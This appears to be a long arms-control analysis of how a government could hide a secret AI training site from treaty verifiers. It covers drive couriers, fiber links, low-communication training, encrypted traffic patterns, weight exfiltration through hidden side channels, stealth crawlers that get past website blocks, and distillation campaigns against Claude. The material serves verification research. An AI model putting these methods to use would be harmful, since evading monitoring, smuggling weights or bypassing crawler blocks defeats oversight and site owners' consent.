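The later stages of training are harder to plan. Developers train the model on problems whose answers software can check, and they write new problems once they see where it fails. A million text problems at 10 kilobytes each take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Programming tasks can be much larger because each may need its own installed software. Ten thousand of them at one gigabyte each would take up 10 terabytes.

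If the researchers live on site and write the new tasks there, five to ten crossings a year might be enough. If they work in another city and exchange drives with the site once a week, the drives would make about 100 crossings a year, counting both directions. A government can reduce the courier traffic, and the chances for malware to get in on a drive, by moving more researchers to the site, but then their colleagues and families may notice that they have gone.

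### What an observer could notice

Finding a hard drive on a traveler is weak evidence that they are a courier for a secret site. Suppose that every courier carries a drive and so does one business traveler in 20. Finding a drive then makes its owner about 20 times as likely to be a courier. If one traveler in ten million is a courier, that raises the chance only to about one in 500,000.

A suitcase with 15 drives is more unusual. If one traveler in 10,000 carried that many, finding them would raise the odds that the traveler is a courier for a secret site to about one in 1,000. Most of the other 999 would be film crews, technicians and people moving a company's archive. These numbers are invented, but the drives would not be proof under more realistic ones either. A site that needs only text can also manage with a few large drives.

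Purchases of drives are no more revealing. Manufacturers ship roughly 100 million hard drives a year, so an order for four would not stand out. The storage system inside the site would be a much larger order. Meta had 240 petabytes of storage for Llama 3, the capacity of 12,000 20-terabyte drives. A supplier would remember a sale of that size, but every large data center buys storage in bulk, so the order would look unusual only if the buyer had no plausible use for it.

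The engineers on the Malaysia trip worried about customs checks. The year before, they had packed all the drives into one piece of luggage, but this time they split them among four suitcases to avoid suspicion. An officer who opened a suitcase would still have found hard drives, which are a legal product, and could not have read their contents if the owner had encrypted them.

Customs officers can catch servers much more easily than hard drives. An inspector can see that a crate of servers does not match its paperwork, and since 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export advanced AI chips or send them through the country. On October 15, 2026, officers at Malaysia's main airport intercepted 30 AI servers worth about $12 million that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export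 controls* (2026). Officers had seized another 72 servers in June.

Investigators can also check whether a server arrived where it should have. In March 2025, when Singapore suspected that Nvidia servers exported to Malaysia were going elsewhere, Malaysia's trade minister said his investigators had found no evidence of them at the data center that had supposedly bought them (Free Malaysia Today, *No evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul*, 2025). Copying a dataset, however, leaves the original in place, so an inspector who visits the owner will find nothing missing.

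The drives taken to Malaysia crossed a border because the chips were abroad. If the data, the site and the people who use the model were all in one country, customs officers would have no chance to inspect the drives. A government that hides a site on its own territory could send them by car.

Couriers' travel patterns can be a more useful sign than the drives they carry. One researcher with a drive is unremarkable, but the same few people traveling every week between an AI institute and a supposed warehouse are harder to explain. To spot this pattern, an intelligence service needs location data or surveillance, and it must already suspect one end of the route. It would have many chances to observe a courier if there were 100 crossings a year, but could easily miss every crossing if there were only five.

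A courier who carries a drive all the way knows where it came from and where it went, even without knowing what is on it. In the Malaysia case, the four travelers, the colleagues who prepared the data and the data center staff who arranged the rental all knew at least part of the plan. Any of them could have revealed the trip without having a drive. An intelligence service that obtained a drive would probably still need someone like them to supply the password or explain where the files had come from.

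## Microsoft's Fairwater network: when a training site needs long-distance fiber

Data centers that train one model together need a cable because they must exchange results every few seconds, and couriers are too slow for that. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked its new Fairwater data center near Atlanta to another in Wisconsin. According to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, the two sites are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) and five states apart.

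Both sites are much larger than the reference site. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates data center sizes from satellite images and company documents, puts Atlanta at 769,000 H100-equivalents and Wisconsin at 446,000.

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* attributes the distance between the company's sites to the availability of land and power. Microsoft calls the network connecting them the AI WAN (wide area network). It runs on dedicated fiber-optic cable, so training data doesn't queue behind other traffic. Microsoft laid some of this cable for the network and repurposed some that it had acquired years earlier.

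Network companies count every strand of glass in a cable separately, so one mile of cable with 100 strands makes 100 fiber miles, and the company's figure of 120,000 miles of fiber for the network is not the length of its route. *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* (Casper, 2026) reports that the American carrier Zayo has 32 million fiber miles on 224,000 miles of route, an average of about 143 strands. At that density, Microsoft's fiber would cover about 840 miles of route, not much more than the distance between the two sites. With a single pair of strands on each route, it would cover 60,000 miles. Microsoft's statements also disagree on how much of the fiber is new. *Infinite scale* (2025) describes all 120,000 miles as new, while the other announcement includes the repurposed cable in the total.

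The only public figure for the AI WAN's capacity comes from a 2025 speech by the Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie, quoted in Lockwood's *multicluster training*, who said the network supports up to 400 terabits per second. Guthrie did not say whether he meant one link or the whole network. For comparison, Microsoft's *Azure networking updates on security, reliability, and high availability* gives more than 4,000 terabits per second for all the long-distance links of its cloud business.

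Neither Fairwater announcement names a model that the two sites trained together. They could hardly have trained one at full scale by then, because Microsoft (2026) did not report the Wisconsin facility fully operational until June 2026. There is firmer evidence from other companies that training across sites works. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) notes that Google trained its Gemini model in several data centers, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* mentions an Nvidia test with a model of 340 billion weights in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

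### Which uses need a link

A site that only trains models, and does so without other sites, needs no outside link. Its chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but that data stays on the internal network. The bandwidths below are rough estimates of what other activities would require, for a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and a trillion-weight model.

| Use | Kind of link | Bandwidth | What could replace the link |
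|---|---|---|---|
| Training at one site | None | None | Not needed |
| Training across sites | Private | 3 gigabits to 1.6 terabits per second | One larger site |
| Practice runs at a second site | Private | 27 gigabits per second | Practice runs on site |
| Answering outside users | Private or internet | 3 gigabits per second | Users on site, or a copy of the weights elsewhere |
| Remote engineers | Private or internet | 0.5 gigabits per second | Engineers on site |
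| Training tasks on the live internet | Internet | 5 gigabits per second | Stored copies of websites |

In the later stages of training, the model attempts set tasks. These practice runs can take place at a second site, as long as it regularly receives the new weights. Sending two terabytes every ten minutes takes 27 gigabits per second. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test in which every chip at the second site waited 7.8 seconds for its weights when all of them drew on the same long link. When one copy crossed the link and the other chips took theirs from that copy, only the first two chips had to wait for the long-distance transfer, which took 2.5 seconds. The load on the link therefore depends on the size of the model and the number of updates, and hardly at all on how many chips are waiting.

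Sending text takes little network capacity. If each of the 100,000 chips produced 1,000 tokens per second at four bytes per token, the whole site would send out 3.2 gigabits per second. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also estimates single-digit gigabits per second, but for one group of racks rather than a whole site. The estimate for remote engineers assumes 100 people, each using a screen-sharing connection of five megabits per second.

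A model that learns to use websites could practice on the real internet. Ten thousand copies, each loading a two-megabyte page every 30 seconds, would need about five gigabits per second. This is the only use in the table that requires contact with strangers' computers. Stored copies of websites avoid this contact, but they go out of date and may not respond as the originals would.

### How much data the sites must exchange

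Suppose a government splits the reference site between two towns. Each half holds a complete copy of the model and works on half of every batch of text. By the end of each step, each half has calculated a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to shift every weight. The halves must combine their gradients before starting the next step, or the two copies will end up with different weights.

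With two bytes for each of a trillion weights, a gradient takes up two terabytes, or 16 terabits. If a step takes 10 seconds, the average traffic in each direction is:

10^12 weights × 2 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second.

Ten seconds is a realistic length for a training step. At that length, the 29-day run would have 250,000 steps of 68 million tokens each. Epoch AI cites a maximum of 63 million tokens per step for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model.

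The average assumes that the halves can send data throughout the step while the chips calculate. If the chips had to stop and wait for the exchange, and the government would accept a delay of only 5 percent, the gradient would have to arrive within half a second, which would require 32 terabits per second.

Even this would fit on one pair of glass strands. Transmitters can send many colors of light through a strand at once, each a separate channel. Epoch AI assumes 64 channels per pair at 800 gigabits per second each, or 51 terabits per second in all. The average traffic would use two of the 64 channels. The transatlantic cable MAREA carries 200 terabits per second.

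Epoch AI's own example shows how much larger such a network could be. It joins 23 sites with 4,800 kilometers of cable to train a model of 72 trillion weights. Each link has to carry 6,000 terabits per second, which takes about 120 pairs of fiber strands. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of what the data centers cost to build. Most of that is for burying cable, at roughly $53,000 per kilometer. At that rate, a 50-kilometer link for the reference site would cost under $3 million, a thousandth of what the chips cost.

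Distance matters less than capacity. Light takes about five microseconds to travel one kilometer of fiber, or 5.5 milliseconds for 1,100 kilometers, which is negligible in a 10-second training step. However, a simulation in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) puts the best separation between two clusters at 10 to 100 kilometers. The simulation covers smaller models on up to 8,192 chips. Their training steps are probably shorter, so each millisecond of delay takes up a larger share of each step.

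Operators can also keep the most time-sensitive exchanges off the long cable. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues place each copy of the model within a single building or part of one, so only the exchange between copies, which tolerates more delay, travels between buildings.

### Training with fewer exchanges

The sites can also exchange results less often. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers introduced a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site starts with the same weights and trains alone for a set number of steps, often dozens or hundreds. It then sends the total change in its weights to the other sites. The sites average these changes, apply the result to the shared model and start the next round from there.

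For the reference site, the savings are dramatic:

| Exchange | Average traffic each way | Total each way in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1.6 terabits per second | 500 petabytes |
| Every 50 steps | 32 gigabits per second | 10 petabytes |
| Every 500 steps | 3.2 gigabits per second | 1 petabyte |
| Every 500 steps, compressed 150-fold | 21 megabits per second | 7 terabytes |

The last total would fit on one hard drive, but it has to arrive in 500 installments, one every 83 minutes.

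*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes how the method developed. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends the model in portions while the chips keep working, which avoids a single large burst of data. Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) lets sites run at different speeds, use different kinds of chips, and continue when another site fails.

Training alone for longer makes the copies less consistent, so some of the computing is wasted. Rahman fits a formula to published experiments:

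share of computing that remains useful = 1 − α × log10(steps between exchanges).

For a model of 250 billion weights, α is about 0.05. Exchanging every 50 steps wastes 9 percent of the computing, and exchanging every 500 steps wastes 13 or 14 percent. The wasted share shrinks as models grow, so it should be somewhat smaller for a trillion-weight model, although nobody has published a test at that size.

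Compression causes a much smaller loss. In training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, the developers made each exchange 146 times smaller with negligible loss of quality, and the chips still spent 94.5 percent of their time computing. The method sends an approximation of each change and adds whatever it left out to the next one. Rahman assumes a 1 percent loss from compression.

The number of copies matters most. Copies that learn from different text can settle on different solutions, and the average of two good solutions may be worse than either. In Rahman's simulations, this effect alone leaves between 90 and 15 percent of the computing useful, depending mainly on the number of copies and the size of the model. If the figure were 90 percent for the two halves of the reference site, and they exchanged compressed results every 500 steps, about 77 percent of their work would be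 useful overall, and the 29-day run would take about 38 days. Splitting the site into hundreds of pieces could waste most of the computing. Harack and colleagues' assumption that training can be split with little loss is therefore plausible for a handful of sites but not for hundreds of very small ones.

Covenant-72B, which more than 70 contributors trained on ordinary hardware, is the largest model trained with a low-communication method under real conditions. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* cites an earlier example, INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights and chips on three continents. A larger experiment, which appeared in June 2025, used a model with 107 billion weights. In *Import AI 418*, Clark (2025) considered it significant because earlier efforts had stopped at 10 to 30 billion. But 0G, a company that promotes the method, acknowledges that the run was a proof of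 concept. It lasted 4,000 steps on a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and software simulated the slow connection.

The reference site's model would be 14 times as large as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes decentralized training at that scale as technically feasible and reports that such runs grow about twentyfold a year. Epoch AI doubts that groups of volunteers will gather enough computing power to catch up with the leading companies this decade. A government that already has 100,000 chips would not have that problem, so the small size of past runs is weak evidence that a state could not train a model this large.

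### What gives a cable away

Crews usually bury a new long-distance cable along a highway or railroad, and they need permission for each stretch of land. Light fades as it travels, so a long cable needs an amplifier every 80 to 100 kilometers, normally in a small fenced hut with its own power supply and cooling. The 1,100 kilometers between Microsoft's sites would take about a dozen amplifiers, but two secret sites less than 80 kilometers apart might need none.

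In an open society, much of this information is public. In April 2026, Zayo announced that it was building six new long-distance routes and listed the cities at both ends of each, including Denver to Chicago and Atlanta to Ashburn, Virginia. It didn't name the main customer, Nvidia, until the two companies announced their partnership in August, but anyone interested had known where to look for construction since April. Similarly, RTTNews' *Lumen Expand Collaboration With Microsoft For Enterprise AI Networking* (2026) names the carrier Lumen as a supplier of connections for Microsoft's data centers.

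Outsiders can also reconstruct routes that no company has announced. In *InterTubes* (2015), Durairajan, Barford and colleagues mapped the US long-distance cable of 20 internet providers. They started with maps some providers had published, then filled the gaps from public records such as permits, right-of-way agreements, environmental studies and leases. Their map had 542 conduits, the buried pipes or trenches that hold cable. Almost 90 percent held cable from at least two of the providers, and 12 conduits held cable from more than 17.

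Sharing a conduit can help or hurt secrecy. A cable in a shared conduit doesn't need its own trench, so satellite images won't show one. But every company in the conduit sends its own crews there, and they may notice a cable that isn't in their records. The study also relied on archives that anyone in the United States can search. A state hiding a training site will classify its cable permits, and the study did not cover cables hidden that way.

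Iraq's air-defense network is a better test case for a government that wants secrecy. On February 16, 2001, American and British aircraft bombed radar and command sites around Baghdad. American officials told reporters that Iraq was connecting its air defenses with fiber-optic cable and that Chinese workers were helping to install it. Buried fiber would have replaced radio links, which are easier to intercept and jam. According to press reports, the planners chose a Friday, the Muslim day of rest, partly to avoid killing the Chinese workers.

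The United States thus knew about the project during construction, and apparently knew enough about the workers to plan around them. Public accounts do not make clear whether satellite images, intercepted calls or informants revealed it. The circumstances were also unusually favorable. American and British aircraft patrolled much of Iraq, United Nations sanctions restricted its imports, and the cable led to radar sites that foreign analysts had studied for years. Analysts would learn much less from a trench between two unremarkable buildings in a large country with thousands of similar trenches. Iraq also needed foreign workers, whom a state with its own telecommunications industry would not need.

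### Leased fiber and military networks

A government could avoid most of the digging by using existing cable. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points to vast amounts of unused ("dark") fiber in the United States that could link data centers for training. Customers supply their own transmitters for dark fiber, so the carrier ordinarily cannot measure how much data passes through it.

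The carrier still has to know which two addresses the strands connect. Leases often run for many years, and the carrier's technicians join the strands, make space for the customer's amplifiers and repair the cable when it is cut. A shell company can sign the contract, but the cable has to end at the secret site or at a nearby junction. A foreign carrier might share its records with the verifier, but one under the cheating government's control would not.

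A military network hides the link even better. It already has trenches, guards and encryption, and its managers are used to connecting buildings without asking what happens inside. Exchanging results every 500 steps would take so little capacity that a modern network could carry the traffic without any new cable, apart from a short branch to each site. But foreign intelligence services already try hard to map such networks and recruit the people who run them. If they learned of a new high-capacity branch to a supposed warehouse, it might attract more attention than it would on a commercial network.

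Physical evidence of fiber is little help in finding a secret site from scratch. Fiber is legal, innocent data centers have plenty of it, and a single site that only trains needs none. The evidence is more useful once the verifier suspects one location. If a state has split its project among several buildings, it has connected them, so an informant or intercepted maintenance record that exposes one cable could lead to all the other sites. This risk partly offsets the advantage of using smaller buildings that each draw less power.

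### What encrypted traffic can show

Encryption hides the content of a message but not necessarily its size, timing or direction. *ScaleAcross* (2026) describes training traffic between data centers as synchronized bursts within very large, long-lasting flows. If the halves of the reference site exchanged gradients after every step, someone monitoring the link could see equal amounts going both ways every 10 seconds, day and night, for about a month. The traffic would also stop about every half hour, when a chip failure halted the run. By contrast, backups mostly go in one direction, and traffic from human users rises and falls over the day.

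That pattern would be much stronger evidence than the presence of a cable, but it is hard to observe. The verifier needs access to the link, which even the carrier normally lacks on leased dark fiber. The owner can also fill the line with meaningless data so that the flow never changes, and the verifier then learns only how much capacity the owner has switched on.

Exchanging results less often weakens the evidence further. A site that exchanges results every 500 steps uses 3.2 gigabits per second, the same as it would use answering users at full capacity. Streaming DiLoCo spreads each exchange over time, so there may be no obvious bursts either. A research institute or a video archive could easily produce the same volume.

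Low traffic can rule out some activities, but it now has to be lower than before to do so. At 100 megabits per second, an uncompressed exchange between the two halves would take 44 hours, so a 29-day run would have time for only about 15. With compression like that used in Covenant-72B, the same exchange would take 18 minutes. Scher and Thiergart have proposed limiting the connections of declared groups of chips, for example 128 at a time, so they can send out text but not gradients. This limit relies on gradients needing more bandwidth than text, and low-communication training narrows that gap.

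At a few kilobits per second, the gap is still wide. MIRI considers a declared data center where inspectors monitor every cable, and asks how much data the owner could still smuggle out through hidden channels such as faint signals in the power lines. If inspectors could hold the leakage to 5 kilobits per second, a model of 70 billion weights at one byte each would need more than three years to get out:

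70 × 10^9 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 5,000 bits per second = 112 million seconds, or about 3.5 years.

At that rate, sending the reference site's two-terabyte model would take about a century. Even a single exchange of gradients, compressed 150-fold, would take eight months. Inspectors can enforce such a limit only at a facility they know about, where they can install monitors and search for hidden hardware. At an undeclared site, the owner decides how much data leaves, and someone can carry the finished model out on a hard drive in an afternoon.

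## AI crawlers and model distillation: traces left by gathering training data

Most training text comes from the web, and someone has to collect it before it can reach the site by courier or cable. Collecting it can put a secret program in contact with computers abroad, whose owners keep records and aren't under the cheating government's control. Even before the site draws any power, those records might show that someone is preparing to train a model.

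### What a website operator sees of a crawler

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically. It starts with a list of addresses, fetches each page, saves the text and adds any links it finds to the list. Large crawlers run on many computers at once and space out their requests so they don't overload any one website.

A website's log normally records the time of each request, the page requested and the visitor's IP address, which is the numerical address of the computer or of an intermediary that passed the request on. Public registers show which network an IP address belongs to, so the website's operator can usually tell a home broadband customer from a server in a cloud data center. The log also records the user agent, a line of text that the visiting software sends as its name. Nobody checks this name, so any program can send the one that an ordinary browser uses.

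Many websites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. Obeying it is voluntary too.

A crawler's behavior is harder to disguise. A person reading a news site opens a few pages, with pauses, while a crawler may request thousands in a row. A small website records little of this, because a crawler may visit it only briefly. Cloudflare, an American company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, can recognize the same visitor on many of them. GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training text, is easy to count because its requests include its name. Cloudflare found that these requests roughly quadrupled in the year to May 2025.

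### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Crawlers that hide their names are harder to identify. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (August 2025) accused Perplexity, whose AI search service answers questions from web pages, of running one. Cloudflare's customers had complained that the service could still read their pages after they had blocked both of its declared crawlers.

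To test this, Cloudflare bought several new domain names and put up pages that no search engine had indexed. It disallowed all crawlers in robots.txt and used its firewall to block Perplexity's declared crawlers. When staff asked Perplexity about the domains, it described their contents in detail. After the firewall blocked the declared crawler, requests came from software that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. These requests came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range, and the addresses and networks kept changing.

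Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's software read robots.txt and stopped, and no unidentified visitor came afterward. The software also stopped when robots.txt allowed access but the website returned a block page.

Cloudflare attributed three to six million requests a day to the undeclared crawler, on top of 20 to 25 million from the declared one. Perplexity replied that those three to six million requests came from other customers of BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers. It said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. That is less than 1.5 percent of the disputed traffic. Perplexity also said that its software is an assistant, not a crawler, because it fetches pages in response to users' questions.

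The test pages are good evidence that something acting for Perplexity got past the block, since hardly anyone else knew the pages existed. They don't show who sent the millions of other requests, which Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity using machine learning and network signals that it described only in general terms.

A verifier would have a harder task than Cloudflare, which already had a suspect and could make the suspect's chatbot fetch a page by asking it a question. A secret program has no public chatbot to ask. The verifier might notice an unnamed crawler on thousands of websites and still be unable to link it to a building or a government.

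The disputed crawler was also far too slow to supply a large training run. If each page yields 1,000 usable tokens, the 17 trillion tokens for the reference site's run would take 17 billion pages, or nearly eight years at six million pages a day. Cloudflare doesn't see the whole web, so the true rate may have been several times higher. To finish in three months, a crawler would need to fetch about 190 million pages a day. Network companies would probably notice crawling at that rate, but a secret program has little reason to do it.

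### Archives that make crawling unnecessary

Common Crawl, an American nonprofit, has been archiving the web since 2008 and gives its archive away. A typical monthly release holds more than two billion pages. Developers have already turned these releases into datasets that anyone can download.

| Collection | Size | Compared with the reference site's 17 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, filtered English text from Common Crawl | 15 trillion tokens | 0.9 times |
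| RedPajama-V2, five languages from Common Crawl | 30 trillion tokens | 1.8 times |
| DCLM-Pool, barely filtered text from Common Crawl | 240 trillion tokens | 14 times |
| Google's search index | Over 100 petabytes | Over 1,400 times as many bytes |

The three datasets overlap, so their sizes can't be added together, and the largest would shrink greatly after filtering. Some developers also use more text than the reference site would. Alibaba, for example, trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. Even so, one free download would cover most of what the reference site needs, and the host of the files would see just one more user downloading a popular dataset.

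A government with a domestic search engine could also copy the text that the engine has already collected. Baidu in China and Yandex in Russia have crawled the web for decades, and foreign websites let their crawlers in because they brought visitors. Their stores are probably smaller than Google's and stronger in their own languages, so Google's index is only a rough guide to their size. Google's index also contains many duplicates and much that is useless for training. But a search company could supply 70 terabytes of text from a store only a small fraction the size of Google's. Copying it would involve a few engineers and managers, all under the government's authority.

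Newer restrictions make old copies of websites more valuable, because they can block future crawlers but don't remove pages from archives already downloaded. By August 2025, more than two and a half million websites had used Cloudflare's tools to refuse AI training.

Web archives have poor coverage of recent events, paywalled material and whole books. A state that is already breaking a treaty could take the books from shadow libraries, websites that share pirated copies. In September 2025, the American AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from such sites. Fortune (2026) reports that the settlement covered about 500,000 works. At 100,000 tokens per book, they would total 50 billion tokens, or 0.3 percent of the reference site's dataset.

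### The distillation accusations of 2026

A developer can also get training data from another company's model. Distillation trains one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling its model, Claude, and doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, described larger campaigns.

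| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Before late February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before late February | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
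| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

Anthropic's figures for Alibaba differ widely. In an earlier letter to US senators, it counted 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. If the letter covered all of June, the extra traffic in July cannot explain the gap, because July would add at most 93 million exchanges even at the reported peak of nearly three million a day. Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter, or the letter's count may have ended early in June.

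These numbers are large for a customer, but they would supply only a small share of the data for a training run. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 300 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of what the reference site needs. Distillation therefore can't replace a web archive. It is useful in the later stages of training, where a few billion tokens of careful reasoning or working code can teach a model skills that are rare in ordinary text.

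The US government took up the accusations in a White House memo of April 23. The memo, signed by the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, accused entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, AP (2026) reported. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, their advisory said that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that the government directed them.

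### How the accused replied

China's embassy called the April memo's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and none of the six companies in the September advisory answered The Next Web's requests for comment. The Chinese government rejected the advisory a day after its release. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that the reply addressed none of the allegations against particular companies.

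China's Ministry of Commerce had already responded to a US accusation over Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot released in July. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summarizes the statement. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said distillation is widespread in both countries. Anthropic agrees that it is common. The dispute is about whose models the companies used and how they got access.

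Fudan University, in Shanghai, sees the memo as an escalation of American technology controls, driven by unease about China's progress. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. It has not published the logs that would let outsiders check its counts.

Other American sources support the general accusation. According to Just Security, OpenAI told Congress in February that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from US models for distillation. But OpenAI is a competitor too, and the three agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own data. It is reasonable to believe that large campaigns took place and to treat the exact counts as one company's estimates.

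### What identified the campaigns

A single request from a distillation campaign, such as one asking the model to act as an expert data analyst, can look like ordinary work. Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronized patterns.

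Finding a campaign doesn't reveal who is behind it. The companies allegedly used proxy services, which resell access to foreign models and open new accounts when a developer bans the old ones. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the campaign's requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic says that it identified the companies from IP addresses, shared infrastructure and request metadata (technical details sent with each request). It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. Timing helped identify MiniMax. The campaign fitted the company's public plans for its next product, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

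A secret program would lack some of this evidence, since its researchers might have no public profiles and it would announce no products. Anthropic also had a short list of suspects because it already knew that these companies trained models. But the campaigns show that a determined developer can make mistakes even while hiding behind thousands of false accounts.

A program can avoid contact with the foreign developer by buying transcripts of its models' conversations from others. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A vendor or an employee of such a service could reveal data gathering that the foreign developer can't see.

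### Data that a program buys, writes or generates

A secret program could also license data. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to pay the publisher News Corp to use content from its newspapers, a deal the Wall Street Journal valued at over $250 million across five years. The publisher's lawyers would see the customer's name and the permitted uses in such a contract. Lawful companies sign these contracts partly to avoid being sued, which would be a minor concern for a government already hiding a treaty violation.

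Synthetic data, which a model generates, need not involve any outsider. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, so a trillion-weight model would need

10^12 weights × 10^12 tokens × 2 = 2 × 10^24 operations

to write a trillion tokens. The reference site could do this in 14 hours at 40 percent of its peak. Generation usually makes poorer use of the chips than training does, so several days is more realistic. The program could start with a model whose developer has published the weights. Software can check generated code and mathematics, but it can't judge a medical diagnosis or a legal argument nearly as well.

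For those subjects, developers pay experts to write problems, model answers and grading rules. If a program needed 10,000 such tasks and each took five hours, the work would take 50,000 hours, or 100 hours from each of 500 contractors. At $85 an hour, it would cost about $4 million. Mercor, an American company that recruits experts for AI developers, said in late 2025 that it paid its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so an order of this size would not stand out.

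| Source | Outsiders involved | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public archive | Host of the files | That someone downloaded a popular dataset |
| Domestic search engine | A few engineers and managers | That the government wanted a copy of the web |
| New crawl | Website operators, network companies | Which pages the crawler took and which networks it used |
| Licensed data | Publishers, lawyers, banks | The customer's name and the permitted uses |
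| Synthetic data | None, if the program runs the model itself | Nothing |
| Queries to a foreign model | Its developer, cloud companies, proxy services | The prompts, the payments and sometimes the people responsible |
| Expert-written tasks | Vendors and hundreds of contractors | Which skills the model is meant to learn |

The contractors may not know who the customer is or where the site is, but their tasks can reveal more about the model's purpose than any amount of web text. For example, an order for thousands of problems in finding software vulnerabilities would be suspicious if it came from a supposed weather institute. A state can keep such orders away from foreign vendors by assigning the work to its own universities and military laboratories. It must then keep hundreds more people quiet, though each knows very little.

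### From the data to the site

A verifier can learn almost nothing from crawling about whether a secret site exists. A government can collect training text years before it signs an agreement, at a university or a search company in another city, and for a purpose that was innocent at the time. A careful secret program would also crawl less than a lawful developer, which needs fresh pages for its customers. A verifier who finds a large unnamed crawler should therefore suspect a commercial company first.

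Mass querying of foreign models is better evidence that someone intends to train a model. Under an agreement, an organization that declared no training would struggle to explain why it had collected 150 million answers. If every weight is used for every token, training a trillion-weight model on one pass through 300 billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, more than the lowest limit in the draft agreements.

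Some of the traffic could have an innocent or less serious explanation. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot allegedly kept some exchanges for training, but many requests came from people who just wanted to use a chatbot. A smaller distillation run might also be legal under the agreement.

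The traffic is also a poor guide to location. Moonshot is based in Beijing, but most of the 5,380 accounts in the network it used for those requests appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. An investigator would learn more by tracking the researchers identified from the metadata. If several of them later disappeared from public life, an intelligence service could try to find out where they had gone.

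Engineers who use a foreign model for their own work can expose much more than a data collector does. SenseTime allegedly used Claude to launch and monitor training runs, so some information about the runs reached an American company. An air gap would prevent this inside a secret site, but not in an outside office where colleagues prepare the data.

A domestic chatbot is not necessarily safer. According to Anthropic, a user who probably had ties to the Chinese military uploaded surveillance records to what they thought was Moonshot's Kimi, and Moonshot forwarded the records to Claude. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests that contained working passwords for a Russian government database. An engineer who asked such a service why a training run had failed could unknowingly send the error log to the United States.

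## DeepSeek: how many engineers a frontier model needs and how visible they are

Even a site stocked with training text and spare parts needs people who can design a model, write the software that trains it and work out why a run is going wrong. DeepSeek is a good basis for estimating how many, because its technical reports name their contributors and sort most of them by type of work.

### The names in the technical reports

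*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), written for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, counts the contributors to DeepSeek's early models. The author lists of *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extend the count to September 2026.

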